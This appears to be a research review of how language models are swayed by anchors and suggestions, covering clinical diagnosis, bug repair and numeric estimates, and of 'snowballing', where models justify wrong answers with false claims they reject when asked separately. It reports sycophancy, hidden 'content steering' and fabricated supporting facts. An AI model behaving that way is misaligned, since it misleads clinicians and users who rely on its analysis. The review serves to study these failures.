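Diagnosis has a right answer, so researchers can check whether following a suggestion helped. The best controlled test in medicine is *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 20 runs per case. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case description alone, and also after seeing a clinician's list that either included the correct diagnosis or left it out. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to do its own analysis.

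The wrong list made models 5.4 percentage points less likely on average to include the correct diagnosis. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting lost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning but 1.7 to 4.4 at higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no clear link to the amount of reasoning.

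The correct list raised inclusion by 20.4 points on average. If a fraction $q$ of clinicians' lists contain the correct diagnosis, the average effect of showing the list is

$$20.4q - 5.4(1 - q)$$

This is positive when $q$ is above about 0.21, so using the lists would help overall even if most of them were wrong. But a model can score well by copying the correct diagnosis from the list, which gives the clinician no new information. A second opinion is most valuable when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases the list made the models perform worse.

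The wrong lists also came with unsuitable next steps, which expert raters graded by potential harm. Of the steps graded as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one run, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting.

Lopez and colleagues found that when the clinician's message began by admitting a lack of confidence, GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to the wrong list and kept the benefit of the correct one. If the models had simply given every clinician's list less weight, they should have lost some of that benefit. The admission may instead have led them to check the list more carefully, though copying the correct list could also have preserved the benefit.

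Patients can also mislead models. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients with cognitive biases lowered the diagnostic accuracy of all six models tested, while ordinary conversation changed accuracy by at most six percentage points.

For software faults, no published experiment seems to have added a deliberately wrong cause to a bug report and compared the resulting diagnosis with the one from the original report. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. It compares a single agent, which saw any theory in the incident report, with a group of agents in which only one saw it. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 5.

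In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and in some repeat runs drove onto it. The reporter blamed the speed control, and all three explanations from the single agent followed that theory. An agent in the group that had not seen the theory found the actual fault, which was that a brief burst of speed had switched off the search for ground where the truck could not drive. In another incident, only the agent that had seen the reporter's theory produced the explanation that both human experts rated fully correct. Removing such theories from reports would have prevented one mistake and caused another. This comparison does not isolate the theory's effect, because the group also had more agents and typically cost about 8.5 times as much.

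Larger studies vary the suggested location of a bug instead of its cause. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) compared agents repairing the same bugs with and without locations suggested by automated tools. The suggestions lowered the success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons, by at most 4.45 percentage points, and agents could often find the relevant code even when every suggested location was wrong. In *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026), by contrast, success rose from 44.7% to about 49% with suggested files and to 52.4% with the correct ones. Neither study shows what happens when a confident human gives the wrong cause.

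*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) has a more suitable design. It gave a repair agent no diagnosis, a low-scoring one or a high-scoring one, and kept the model, tools and budget the same. However, only six bugs had all three versions, and a low score doesn't always mean a wrong diagnosis. In a check of diagnoses that had scored zero, four traced the cause correctly but proposed a different place to fix it.

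### Anchoring or sycophancy?

A model may also follow a suggestion out of sycophancy, which is deference to what the user seems to want or believe. If a user writes "I think the answer is 160", a shift toward 160 could come from anchoring, sycophancy or a reasonable use of the user's knowledge. Changing the source of the number helps to separate them:

| Wording | Does the number carry information? | Does the user seem to favour it? | What could cause a shift |
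|---|---|---|---|
| "A random number generator produced 160." | No | No | Anchoring |
| "160" with no source | Unclear | Possibly | Any of the three |
| "A previous analysis suggested 160." | Yes | Perhaps slightly | Anchoring or use of information |
| "I think it's 160." | Yes | Yes | Any of the three |
| "I hope it's 160, but I have no evidence." | No | Yes | Anchoring or sycophancy |

The random number is the cleanest test of anchoring. Subtracting its effect from the effect of the hopeful user in the last row would estimate sycophancy. An unattributed number is a less clear test, because the model may assume that the user mentioned it for a reason. Attributing the number to a third party does not fully solve this problem. *CBEval* (2024) used the sentence "Your friend guesses 750", but a user might well want to agree with a friend.

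By this test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed little pure anchoring in Jhang's study, because they followed numbers from a "reliable" source but not random ones. The prompt never indicated which answer the user wanted, so the models were more likely using the numbers as information than being sycophantic.

The T-shirt experiment suggests something similar. A price from "a previous analysis", with no person named, influenced Claude more than the manager's price did, and influenced GPT about as much. Sycophancy should make the manager's price especially influential, because the user presumably has to work with the manager. But the experiment can't rule out sycophancy, because it didn't include random prices or users stating their own view.

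In Lou and Sun's tests, GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed "expert" predictions even when instructed to disregard them. This also suggests that sycophancy was not the only cause, since a purely sycophantic model would have obeyed the instruction. Lopez and colleagues likewise found that models adopted ideas from a clinician's list despite instructions to analyse the case independently. They call this "content steering" to distinguish it from open agreement with the user. It can be harder to notice because the model presents the clinician's ideas as its own analysis.

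Sycophancy may matter more when the prompt pushes the model toward a verdict. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) asked models whether code showed signs of poor design, then added leading wording, such as a false premise or a misleading hint, without changing the code. The leading wording changed 40% to 72% of the models' decisions. For one type of flaw, Llama 3.1 found half of the real cases with neutral wording and almost none with leading wording. A false premise can act as an anchor as well as a sign of what the user believes, so these figures don't measure sycophancy alone.

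Users can also steer a model toward an answer they hope is false. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed answers to patients' questions and found that models often accepted the patient's assumed diagnosis. For example, when a patient asked about lymphoma, a model discussed it without first asking about other symptoms. A frightened patient presumably hopes to be wrong, so the answer is unlikely to be an attempt to please. The model may have deferred to the patient's belief or simply answered the question as asked.

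## Do models anchor for the same reasons as people?

Psychologists have four main explanations for anchoring in people. A person may take the anchor as a hint, start from it and adjust too little, recall mainly facts that fit it, or stop adjusting once more thought is no longer worth the effort. Researchers can check each explanation's predictions in a model. But psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right, so researchers have no settled human mechanism to compare a model with.

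### The anchor as a hint

People usually have a reason for mentioning a number, so if an experimenter asks whether the river Elbe is longer or shorter than 890 kilometres, a participant may reasonably suppose that the true length is near 890. *Comparing Is Believing* (1999) describes this "conversational inference" as one account of anchoring, but an insufficient one.

Hints don't fully explain anchoring in people, because people also anchor on numbers that are obviously random or absurd. Strack and Mussweiler found anchoring even when they told participants that the anchors were random. Absurd anchors, such as 45,000 kilometres for the length of the Elbe (which is 1,165 kilometres long), had at least as strong an effect as plausible ones. Hints may still explain part of the effect, since *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, found weaker or no anchoring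 when the number was random.

In Jhang's study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed numbers from a "reliable" source but not random numbers, which is what the hint account predicts. The account therefore fits these two models better than it fits people.

The idea that models anchor because they infer what a speaker meant by the number fits smaller models less well. The base versions of Llama and Qwen usually moved toward a slot machine number, although nobody had trained them to hold a conversation. They may have learned from ordinary text that a number just before a question often has something to do with the answer. That association would shift their estimates much as a hint does, even if the models made no guess about what a speaker meant.

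### Adjusting too little

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, move toward a better answer and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found a reason for stopping, which is that people settle for the first value that seems plausible. If $l$ and $h$ are the lowest and highest values that a person finds plausible, an anchor $a$ leads to

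$$\text{estimate} = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } a > h \\ a & \text{if } l \le a \le h \\ l & \text{if } a < l \end{cases}$$

Someone who thinks a whale could be 20 to 40 metres long would answer 40 whether the anchor was 49 or 900. Someone who knows less about whales has a wider range and should anchor more.

Anchors inside the plausible range are a problem for this account. Strack and Mussweiler point to an experiment in which people valued a house with a list price of $74,900 after seeing prices between $65,900 and $83,900. All of these prices were plausible, so participants had no obvious reason to adjust and no guide to how far, yet the prices still influenced their valuations.

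Epley and Gilovich at first applied the account only to anchors that people produce themselves. A person who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water, knowing that the answer must be lower. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants described adjusting only from anchors of this kind. Those who nodded while answering also stayed closer to these anchors than those who shook their heads, but the movement made no difference when the experimenter supplied the anchor. Later researchers, including Simmons and colleagues (2010), stopped separating the two kinds of anchor.

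Some model results fit this account. It could explain why gpt-oss-120B followed anchors for invented quantities, where almost any value is plausible, but not for well-known facts, where the plausible range should be narrow.

The T-shirt experiment by Cohen and Hage-Youssef fits the adjustment explanation less well. If models adjusted to the edge of a plausible range, a suggested price of $1,000 should have raised their prices as much as one of $90 or $100, but it raised them much less. People seem to show the opposite pattern. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, more extreme anchors had larger effects. But the T-shirt prices were advice from a named source, and people might also dismiss an intern who suggested $1,000. Giving people the same prompts would test whether models differ from them here.

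Adjustment is also a process, and researchers can ask people to report its steps. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a price negotiation study in which participants gave every intermediate value. The values moved steadily away from the anchor in shrinking steps. A model that answers with a single number writes no intermediate values, but a reasoning model might.

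Huang and colleagues come closest to checking whether models start from the anchor and adjust away from it. They had a language model search DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for mentions of the anchor, and found fewer mentions on questions where the anchor had little effect. This does not show adjustment, because they didn't record whether DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in this way. A mention could also be a remark that the anchor is irrelevant.

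### Recalling facts that fit the anchor

Strack and Mussweiler call their explanation of anchoring selective accessibility. When people consider whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, they test the idea that it is 3,000 miles long by looking for facts that fit, such as how far the United States extends from north to south. Those facts are then easier to recall when they estimate the length. An anchor of 200 miles would instead make them think of the river's course through Louisiana.

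They tested this idea by changing the question between the comparison and the estimate. In one study, 32 people compared a dimension of the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral with an anchor, then estimated either that dimension or another one. For example, a participant might compare the gate's height with 150 metres and then estimate its width. If the number alone caused anchoring, changing the dimension should not matter. But the estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations for the same dimension and by only 0.24 for a different one.

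In another study, the second question was sometimes about a very different object. People who had compared the Antarctic's winter temperature with a high anchor tended to give lower estimates for Hawaii than people given a low anchor. Facts about the Antarctic do not apply to Hawaii, so people may have used them as a contrast. Both studies had only eight people in each condition.

Later evidence is mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also found weaker effects when the anchor came from a different dimension, and its earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported the same pattern in an experiment. Selective accessibility would explain this pattern, but so would people treating the anchor as a hint, since a gate's height is a poor hint about its width. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* concluded that its results fit adjustment better than selective accessibility. Röseler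 and colleagues consider selective accessibility falsified, citing two other studies.

Selective accessibility predicts that a model will anchor more when it has to compare the anchor with the target. Huang and colleagues' results seem to support this, since eight of their eleven models showed anchoring on a larger share of comparative questions than of irrelevant-number questions. However, the two smallest models and Falcon3-7B showed the reverse. The two tests also used different questions and different measures of anchoring, and only the comparative test had the model write "Higher" or "Lower" first.

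Jhang's prompts with random numbers also asked the models to compare the number with the target, but the newest models' estimates barely moved. For those models, making the comparison is apparently not enough to cause anchoring.

A better experiment would keep the question and the number the same, then vary whether the prompt asks for a comparison and whether that comparison concerns the same dimension as the question. No published study of models seems to have done this. Researchers could also test the recall step. After comparing Gandhi's age with 140, a model should assign more probability to statements about his old age than after comparing it with 9.

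Huang and colleagues describe what they found inside Llama as a shallow form of selective accessibility, because the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the answer through the early layers. But their experiment shows only that the model used those words, not that it retrieved facts that fit the anchor, which is the central claim of the human theory.

### When more thought costs too much

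Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Quentin Huys argued in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018) that it can be sensible to stop adjusting an estimate early. Each adjustment improves the estimate but takes time, so at some point the improvement is worth less than the time.

A simplified version shows what this implies. Suppose each adjustment leaves a fraction $r$ of the remaining distance between the current estimate and $u$, the estimate that unlimited thought would produce. After $n$ adjustments from an anchor $a$, the estimate is

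$$x_n = u + r^n (a - u)$$

Two people who start from different anchors end up $r^n$ times as far apart as the anchors, so $r^n$ is the anchoring index. With $r = 0.7$, three adjustments give an index of 0.34 and six give 0.12. If each adjustment costs $c$, each unit of error costs $v$, and anchors are typically a distance $D$ from $u$, the total cost is $vDr^n + cn$. Treating $n$ as continuous, the cost is lowest when

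$$r^n = \frac{c}{vD \ln(1/r)}$$

Doubling the cost of an adjustment therefore doubles the anchoring index, and doubling the reward for accuracy halves it.

Röseler and colleagues report that Lieder's group found more anchoring when people had to pay more for their time. They add that the task differed so much from the usual anchoring tasks that it may not have measured anchoring. Their own four preregistered studies, with 898 participants in total, found no effect of time pressure on anchoring.

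In one of these studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint equal to about half or twice the true length. Estimates were 1,567 kilometres longer on average after high hints than after low ones, and a time limit did not reliably increase the gap. People with the limit finished in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried. A second study, which gives stronger evidence, limited people to seven seconds per question. This cut their average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds without increasing anchoring. The other two studies used less common ways of answering, and anchoring largely disappeared in both. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086).

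Rewards have not clearly reduced anchoring either. Tversky and Kahneman's payments for accuracy made no difference, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found little or no effect of incentives. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* did find weaker anchoring in studies with incentives, but those studies may have differed in other ways. The metastudy also found that people anchor more when they have to keep something else in mind, which is the best support for the idea that adjustment takes effort.

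The matching prediction for models is that more computation should reduce anchoring. The evidence is mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not anchor reliably less when it could reason for longer. In Takenami and colleagues' negotiations, reasoning reduced anchoring in only one of the two unwarned buyer models that used it.

Owusu and Feldman suggest that a trade-off between uncertainty and computation might explain why their models anchored more when they were less certain. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their method, because the models wrote no reasoning and a network of this kind applies the same layers to every token, however hard the question is. A model therefore could not stop early on one question and compute longer on another. Limited computation could still make all its estimates worse without any such trade-off.

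### How reliable are the human findings?

Anchoring after a comparison is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, and it remains large after corrections for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results. If estimates in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a random person shown the high anchor gives a higher estimate than a random person shown the low one about 72% of the time.

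However, the size of the effect varies widely. About 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so no single human figure can serve as a benchmark for models.

The evidence is weaker for incidental anchors, which are numbers people happen to see without comparing them with anything, such as the number on an athlete's shirt. The meta-analysis found reduced or no effects for them. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, concludes that the published evidence can't be taken at face value because of publication bias. It cites one positive result from the sale of 1,477 cars, but the effect was small (about 0.2 standard deviations), and the anchor was in plain view and somewhat related to the bids.

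A much larger replication of a 2008 study of incidental anchors found no effect, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*. Röseler and colleagues likewise report that a later study failed to reproduce anchoring by numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice.

The slot machine sentence is closer to an incidental anchor than to the wheel of fortune, so people might barely respond to it. Owusu and Feldman's small models usually moved toward the slot machine number, but that isn't good evidence that they anchor as people do. In this procedure, a model that ignores the number may be more like a person than one that moves toward it.

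What strengthens or weakens anchoring is also less well established than the effect itself. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page that tracks attempts to replicate Epley and Gilovich's 2006 paper, lists two replications. One found evidence against the claim that warning people in advance changes how far they adjust. The other, from 2024, confirmed anchoring but found that warnings and mental load did not change its strength, which conflicts with the metastudy's result on mental load.

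Researchers also have trouble telling which people are more prone to anchoring. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that individuals' scores are unreliable. Researchers comparing a model with people therefore have to use a group average, not a typical person's score.

### People and models on the same questions

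Few studies compare people and models directly. In the most useful one, by Lou and Sun, GPT-4 anchored somewhat less than people had on the same questions. But many of the hints were informative, so sensible use of evidence could explain much of the anchoring in both GPT-4 and people.

*Anchors in the Machine* describes another comparison, in which Gaurav Suri and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human participants and found that estimates shifted between high and low anchors. Valencia-Clavijo's own comparison with the 1974 experiment is looser, because it compares people's answers with the models' expected values, and the paper presents the human figure only as historical context.

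*The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) contains human estimates that would allow a much larger comparison. Owusu and Feldman took their questions and anchors from this dataset, as did the later study of circuits, but neither study compared the models' estimates with the human ones.

The Gandhi question shows why comparing models with people needs care. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) also used 64 and 79 as the plausible anchors for Gandhi's age. They set plausible anchors about one standard deviation below and above a calibration group's average guess. That average was therefore probably around 71 or 72, and the two anchors were about equally far from what people already believed.

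Gandhi's true age at death is much closer to the high anchor than to the low one, so the same anchors are a different test for a model that knows his age than for people who don't. The procedures also differed. Strack and Mussweiler asked people to compare Gandhi's age with the anchor, while Owusu and Feldman only mentioned a slot machine.

One remedy is to choose anchors from each model's own unanchored answers, as Jacowitz and Kahneman did with people. This works only if the answers vary, and GPT-4's often do not. Researchers could instead set anchors at fixed relative distances from the model's usual answer, then use the same relative distances for people.

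### Obstacles to a fair comparison

Classic anchoring experiments are in the models' training data, which complicates even a well-matched comparison with people. A model trained on descriptions of the wheel of fortune experiment could reproduce the human result without being influenced by the anchor in the usual way, or it could recognise the experiment and give the correct percentage.

New questions help only with models trained before the questions were published. Huang and colleagues published theirs in 2025, so the training data for newer models may include those as well.

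Standardised effect sizes are also a misleading way to compare models with people. People's answers vary because people know different things, whereas repeated answers from one model vary because the software samples tokens at random. Suppose the average estimate is ten years higher with a high anchor than with a low one, both in people and in a model. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 12 years, the effect is 0.83 standard deviations, close to the average in the meta-analysis. If the model's estimates have a standard deviation of 2 years, the same ten-year difference is 5 standard deviations. A lower temperature could make the standardised effect larger still.

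The anchoring index avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the spread of the answers. But extra runs of one model on one prompt only make that result more precise. They don't show whether it holds for other models or wordings, much as asking one person the same question 100 times would reveal little about people in general.

The hardest problem is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports that people anchor less when they know more about a subject, and Owusu and Feldman see a parallel with their finding that models resist anchors when they are certain of the answer. But nearly every explanation of anchoring predicts this pattern. Someone who is sure of the answer needs a hint less, considers a narrower range of values plausible and gains less from further thought. In a model, the softmax formula alone can produce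 the pattern.

Experiments are more informative when the explanations predict different results. If anchoring fell sharply when the question changed from a gate's height to its width, the model would be less likely to be simply copying the number, but it could still be using the number as a hint. The case for selective accessibility would be much stronger if comparing Gandhi's age with 140 also raised the probability the model gives to facts about his old age, and suppressing those facts inside the network reduced the shift in its estimate.

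## Do models defend wrong answers that they can recognise as wrong?

GPT-4's false factorization of 9677 was one of many such errors. In April and May 2023, Zhang and colleagues put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Whenever either model answered wrongly, it went on to justify its answer. The researchers then asked the same model, in a new session, about the false claim in its justification. Averaged across three kinds of question, GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

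### Primes, senators and flights

The questions came in three sets of 500. The first set was about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the second was about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another.

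All the numbers were prime, none of the senators existed and none of the routes was possible, so the right answer was always "yes" for primes and "no" for senators and flights. Zhang and colleagues chose these questions so that a model could support a wrong answer only with a specific, easily checked falsehood, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight that was not on the list.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both used greedy decoding. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's. To check a false factorization, such as the one given for 9677, the researchers asked about each factor separately and counted the claim as snowballed if the model rejected it.

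| Questions | GPT-3.5: wrong answers | GPT-3.5: false claims rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(The 68.6% seems to be a slip, because the published counts, 98 of 153, give 64.1%.)

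Random guessing would produce 50% errors. GPT-4 made errors much more often than that on every set, so it favoured the wrong answer.

In one of the senator replies, GPT-4 supported a wrong answer with a mix of true and false facts. It said "Yes", a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. It added that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, which is true, and later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School, which is false but consistent with the "Yes". When the researchers asked separately whether the University of Pennsylvania was Hale's alma mater, GPT-4 said no, it was Bowdoin.

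### Answering first, and problems too long for one step

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when a model answers before explaining and the problem takes more steps than the network can complete while producing one token. The opening "Yes" or "No" is then partly a guess.

They supported the point about steps with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A network applies the same layers to every token, so it can do a lot in parallel within each layer but cannot add rounds of computation for a larger problem. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, in a single step, such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are roughly those that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve at any size. Theorists believe that the number of rounds needed to find a route through a network of flights grows with the size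 of the flight network, which would put this problem outside the class. The case that primality testing is also outside it is weaker, because it also assumes that no method can test primes with very little working memory.

The result applies only to problems above a certain size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and their questions were small. Every list of flights had the same layout, and no possible trip took more than two flights. Checking whether city B connects to city E only requires finding the one city with a flight to E and seeing whether B has a flight to that city. Dividing a number below 20,000 by the 34 primes up to 139 is enough to determine whether it is prime, and none of those divisions depends on another. A model with a fixed number of layers could in principle do either task. The senator questions require a search through memory, which the theorem does not cover.

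Complexity theory therefore explains why no model could answer very large versions of these puzzles in one token, but not why GPT-4 failed on the versions it was given. The observation that the models answered before doing any visible work and were usually wrong does not depend on complexity theory.

### Asking for the reasoning first

When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and GPT-3.5's from 60.1% to 9.4%. With the prompt, both models got every senator question right.

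GPT-4 still made 58 errors, and 55 of them (about 95%) contained a false claim that it rejected when asked separately. That percentage can mislead, because the number of snowballed errors had fallen from 1,086 to 55. The remaining errors do show that a model can also make false claims to support a mistake from the middle of its reasoning. In one flight puzzle, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three options from city E when there were two, then listed a nonexistent flight to city C as the third.

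The prompt did not help every model. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues added Llama-2-70B-chat, which was wrong on 66.7% of questions without the prompt and 66.9% with it. The prompt lowered the model's error rate on questions about flights and senators but raised it from 49.6% to 73.4% on questions about primes.

The prompt also worked less well on questions with several parts, such as which of three states had ever had a senator who attended Princeton. GPT-4 got 57% of these wrong on average, and about 78% of those errors were snowballed. Having three chances to fail does not explain the error rate. If GPT-4 had made errors on each part as often as it did on single questions, it would have failed on about 12% of the flight questions, 21% of the prime questions and none of the senator questions, but it failed on 40%, 70% and 60%. Zhang and colleagues read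 the replies and found that the models had gone back to committing to answers early. However, some of the prime errors may not be errors, because the published example asks whether any of three supposed primes is not prime, and one of them, 2171, is composite (13 × 167).

Raising the temperature made little difference. At 0.9, GPT-4 was wrong on 81.7% of the original questions and rejected 84.9% of its false claims. If GPT-4 had been almost undecided between "Yes" and "No", the extra randomness should have moved its error rate toward 50%, so it apparently had a clear preference for one first token on most questions. The researchers also tested Llama 2 with beam search, which develops several candidate replies at once (here ten) and keeps the most probable. Errors fell on the prime number questions and rose on the senator questions, leaving the average error rate at 66.7%.

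### Did the models know better?

On the prime questions, a model may reject its own false claims in a new session only because it tends to answer "no", not because it recognises them as false. The right answer was "yes" to every prime question and "no" to every check on a false factor. A model that answers "no" to 90% of questions about numbers, whatever the numbers are, would get 90% of the primes wrong and then reject 90% of its false factors. This would look like severe snowballing, but the model could do it without any arithmetic.

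Both models do seem to have leaned toward "no". Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, mixed the same 500 primes with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. When asked for only a yes or no, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 59.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 50.5%, no better than chance.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the lean toward "not prime". In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 got 32.2% of the primes right. If it did equally well on primes in the other study, its 50.5% overall accuracy means it got 68.8% of the composites right. It would then have said "not prime" to 68% of the primes and 69% of the composites, so its answer would have barely depended on whether the number was prime. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would have said "not prime" to 75% of the primes and 94% of the composites, which suggests a strong lean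 toward that answer and some ability to tell primes from composites. These figures are approximate because the two studies worded their prompts differently.

Zhang and colleagues' own rerun in March 2024 supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5's error rate on primes had risen from 67.8% to 94.6%, and the share of its false factors that it rejected had risen from 36.9% to 99.4%. A stronger lean toward "no" explains both increases, while better arithmetic could explain only the extra rejections.

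A change in which answer the model favours could also explain part of the improvement on primes with step-by-step prompting, since a model that always answers "prime" scores perfectly on a set made up only of primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a test of 500 composites with no factor below 30. With a step-by-step prompt, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime. It typically listed the possible divisors and stated that none worked, without doing the divisions.

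Chen and colleagues found that the same version of GPT-4 was right on 84.0% of their mixed set with step-by-step prompting. This score may not reflect real skill, because they drew their composites at random, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%.

In the original test on primes, GPT-3.5 accepted 63% of its false factors when asked about them separately, so most of those errors do not count as snowballing in the strict sense. They may reflect poor arithmetic instead.

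The flight and senator questions avoid this flaw because the right answer was "no" both to the question and to the check. A model that made an error and then recognised it had to say "yes" first and "no" later, which a constant lean towards either answer cannot produce. The main finding holds without the prime-number questions, since on the other two sets GPT-4 rejected 740 of its 877 false claims (84%) and GPT-3.5 rejected 494 of its 563 (88%).

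The rejection rates could still be somewhat too high if the models tended to reject any claim, true or false. GPT-4 did confirm that Hale had represented New Hampshire, so it did not reject everything. Asking about a matching set of true claims about flights and college records would show how many of the rejections came from knowledge.

### Wrong answers that models do not take back

Open questions also avoid a lean toward "yes" or "no". Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, gave three small models requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept only wrong answers that the model's separate replies contradicted, then prefilled each one and let the model continue.

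The models rarely retracted the answers. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers to requests like the one about New York and 15% of those about the children of named parents. Qwen2.5-7B retracted 11% and 3%, and OLMo-2-7B retracted 13% and 1.5%. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often retract what they have written.

A model can fail to take back a wrong answer without defending it. On requests like the New York one, Llama stopped writing right after the name in 74% of cases (including those where the answer was right), so it added no false support. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name to keep it writing, it took back 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. The extra word made no difference on the questions about parents and children.

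Yang and Jia also examined the models' internal activations just after each answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to separate right answers from wrong ones on other question sets. On the models' own answers, the probe was much better at predicting which ones the model would take back than which ones were wrong. Yang and Jia conclude that a model momentarily "believes" its wrong answer, even though it can supply the contradicting fact when asked. Pushing the activations toward "wrong" made the models take back more than 70% of their answers, including many right ones, while pushing them toward "right" made the models take back almost none.

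If this is correct, the model has learned a fact that contradicts its answer but does not use that fact while writing. It would then be too strong to say that the model defends an answer it knows is wrong.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses this gap to correct errors. The model drafts a reply, writes questions to check it, answers them separately and then revises the draft. These answers were usually more accurate than the corresponding claims in the draft. The method worked better when the model could not see the draft while answering, because it was less likely to repeat the draft's errors.

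Models may also give some probability to the right answer when they choose a wrong one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), this happened in 16% to 47% of wrong answers across 18 models, and the share rose with model size. In most wrong answers, the right one had little probability.

### Does the effect persist in newer models?

The March 2024 rerun seems to be the latest published repetition of the full experiment. In it, GPT-4 was still wrong on 75.9% of the questions and rejected 93.4% of its false claims. *HALoGEN* (2025) reuses the senator and flight questions, but it tells models to answer yes or no first, so it doesn't measure how often they commit to an answer early without being told to.

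Newer studies mostly use "snowballing" more loosely, to mean that one error leads to others, without checking whether the model can recognise the later errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long factual answers from Qwen3 models of different sizes. A false claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion.

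Part of that increase comes from using a ratio. In the smallest model, 74% of claims were false even after a true one, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. The larger model made fewer false claims overall, but the gap also grew in absolute terms. The figures imply that the chance of a false claim was 74% after a true claim and about 80% after a false one in the smallest model, compared with 29% and about 50% in the larger one.

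*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in conversations about images. Each model answered six questions in a row about each of 2,000 images. The third question assumed something false, such as an object that was not in the picture, and the next two built on it. The last included an instruction to look closely at the image again. The table shows the percentage of right answers from six of the models, as graded by GPT-5.

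| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 (false premise) | Question 5 | Question 6 (look again) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 62.6 | 78.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.8 | 36.5 | 43.1 | 17.6 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 33.1 |

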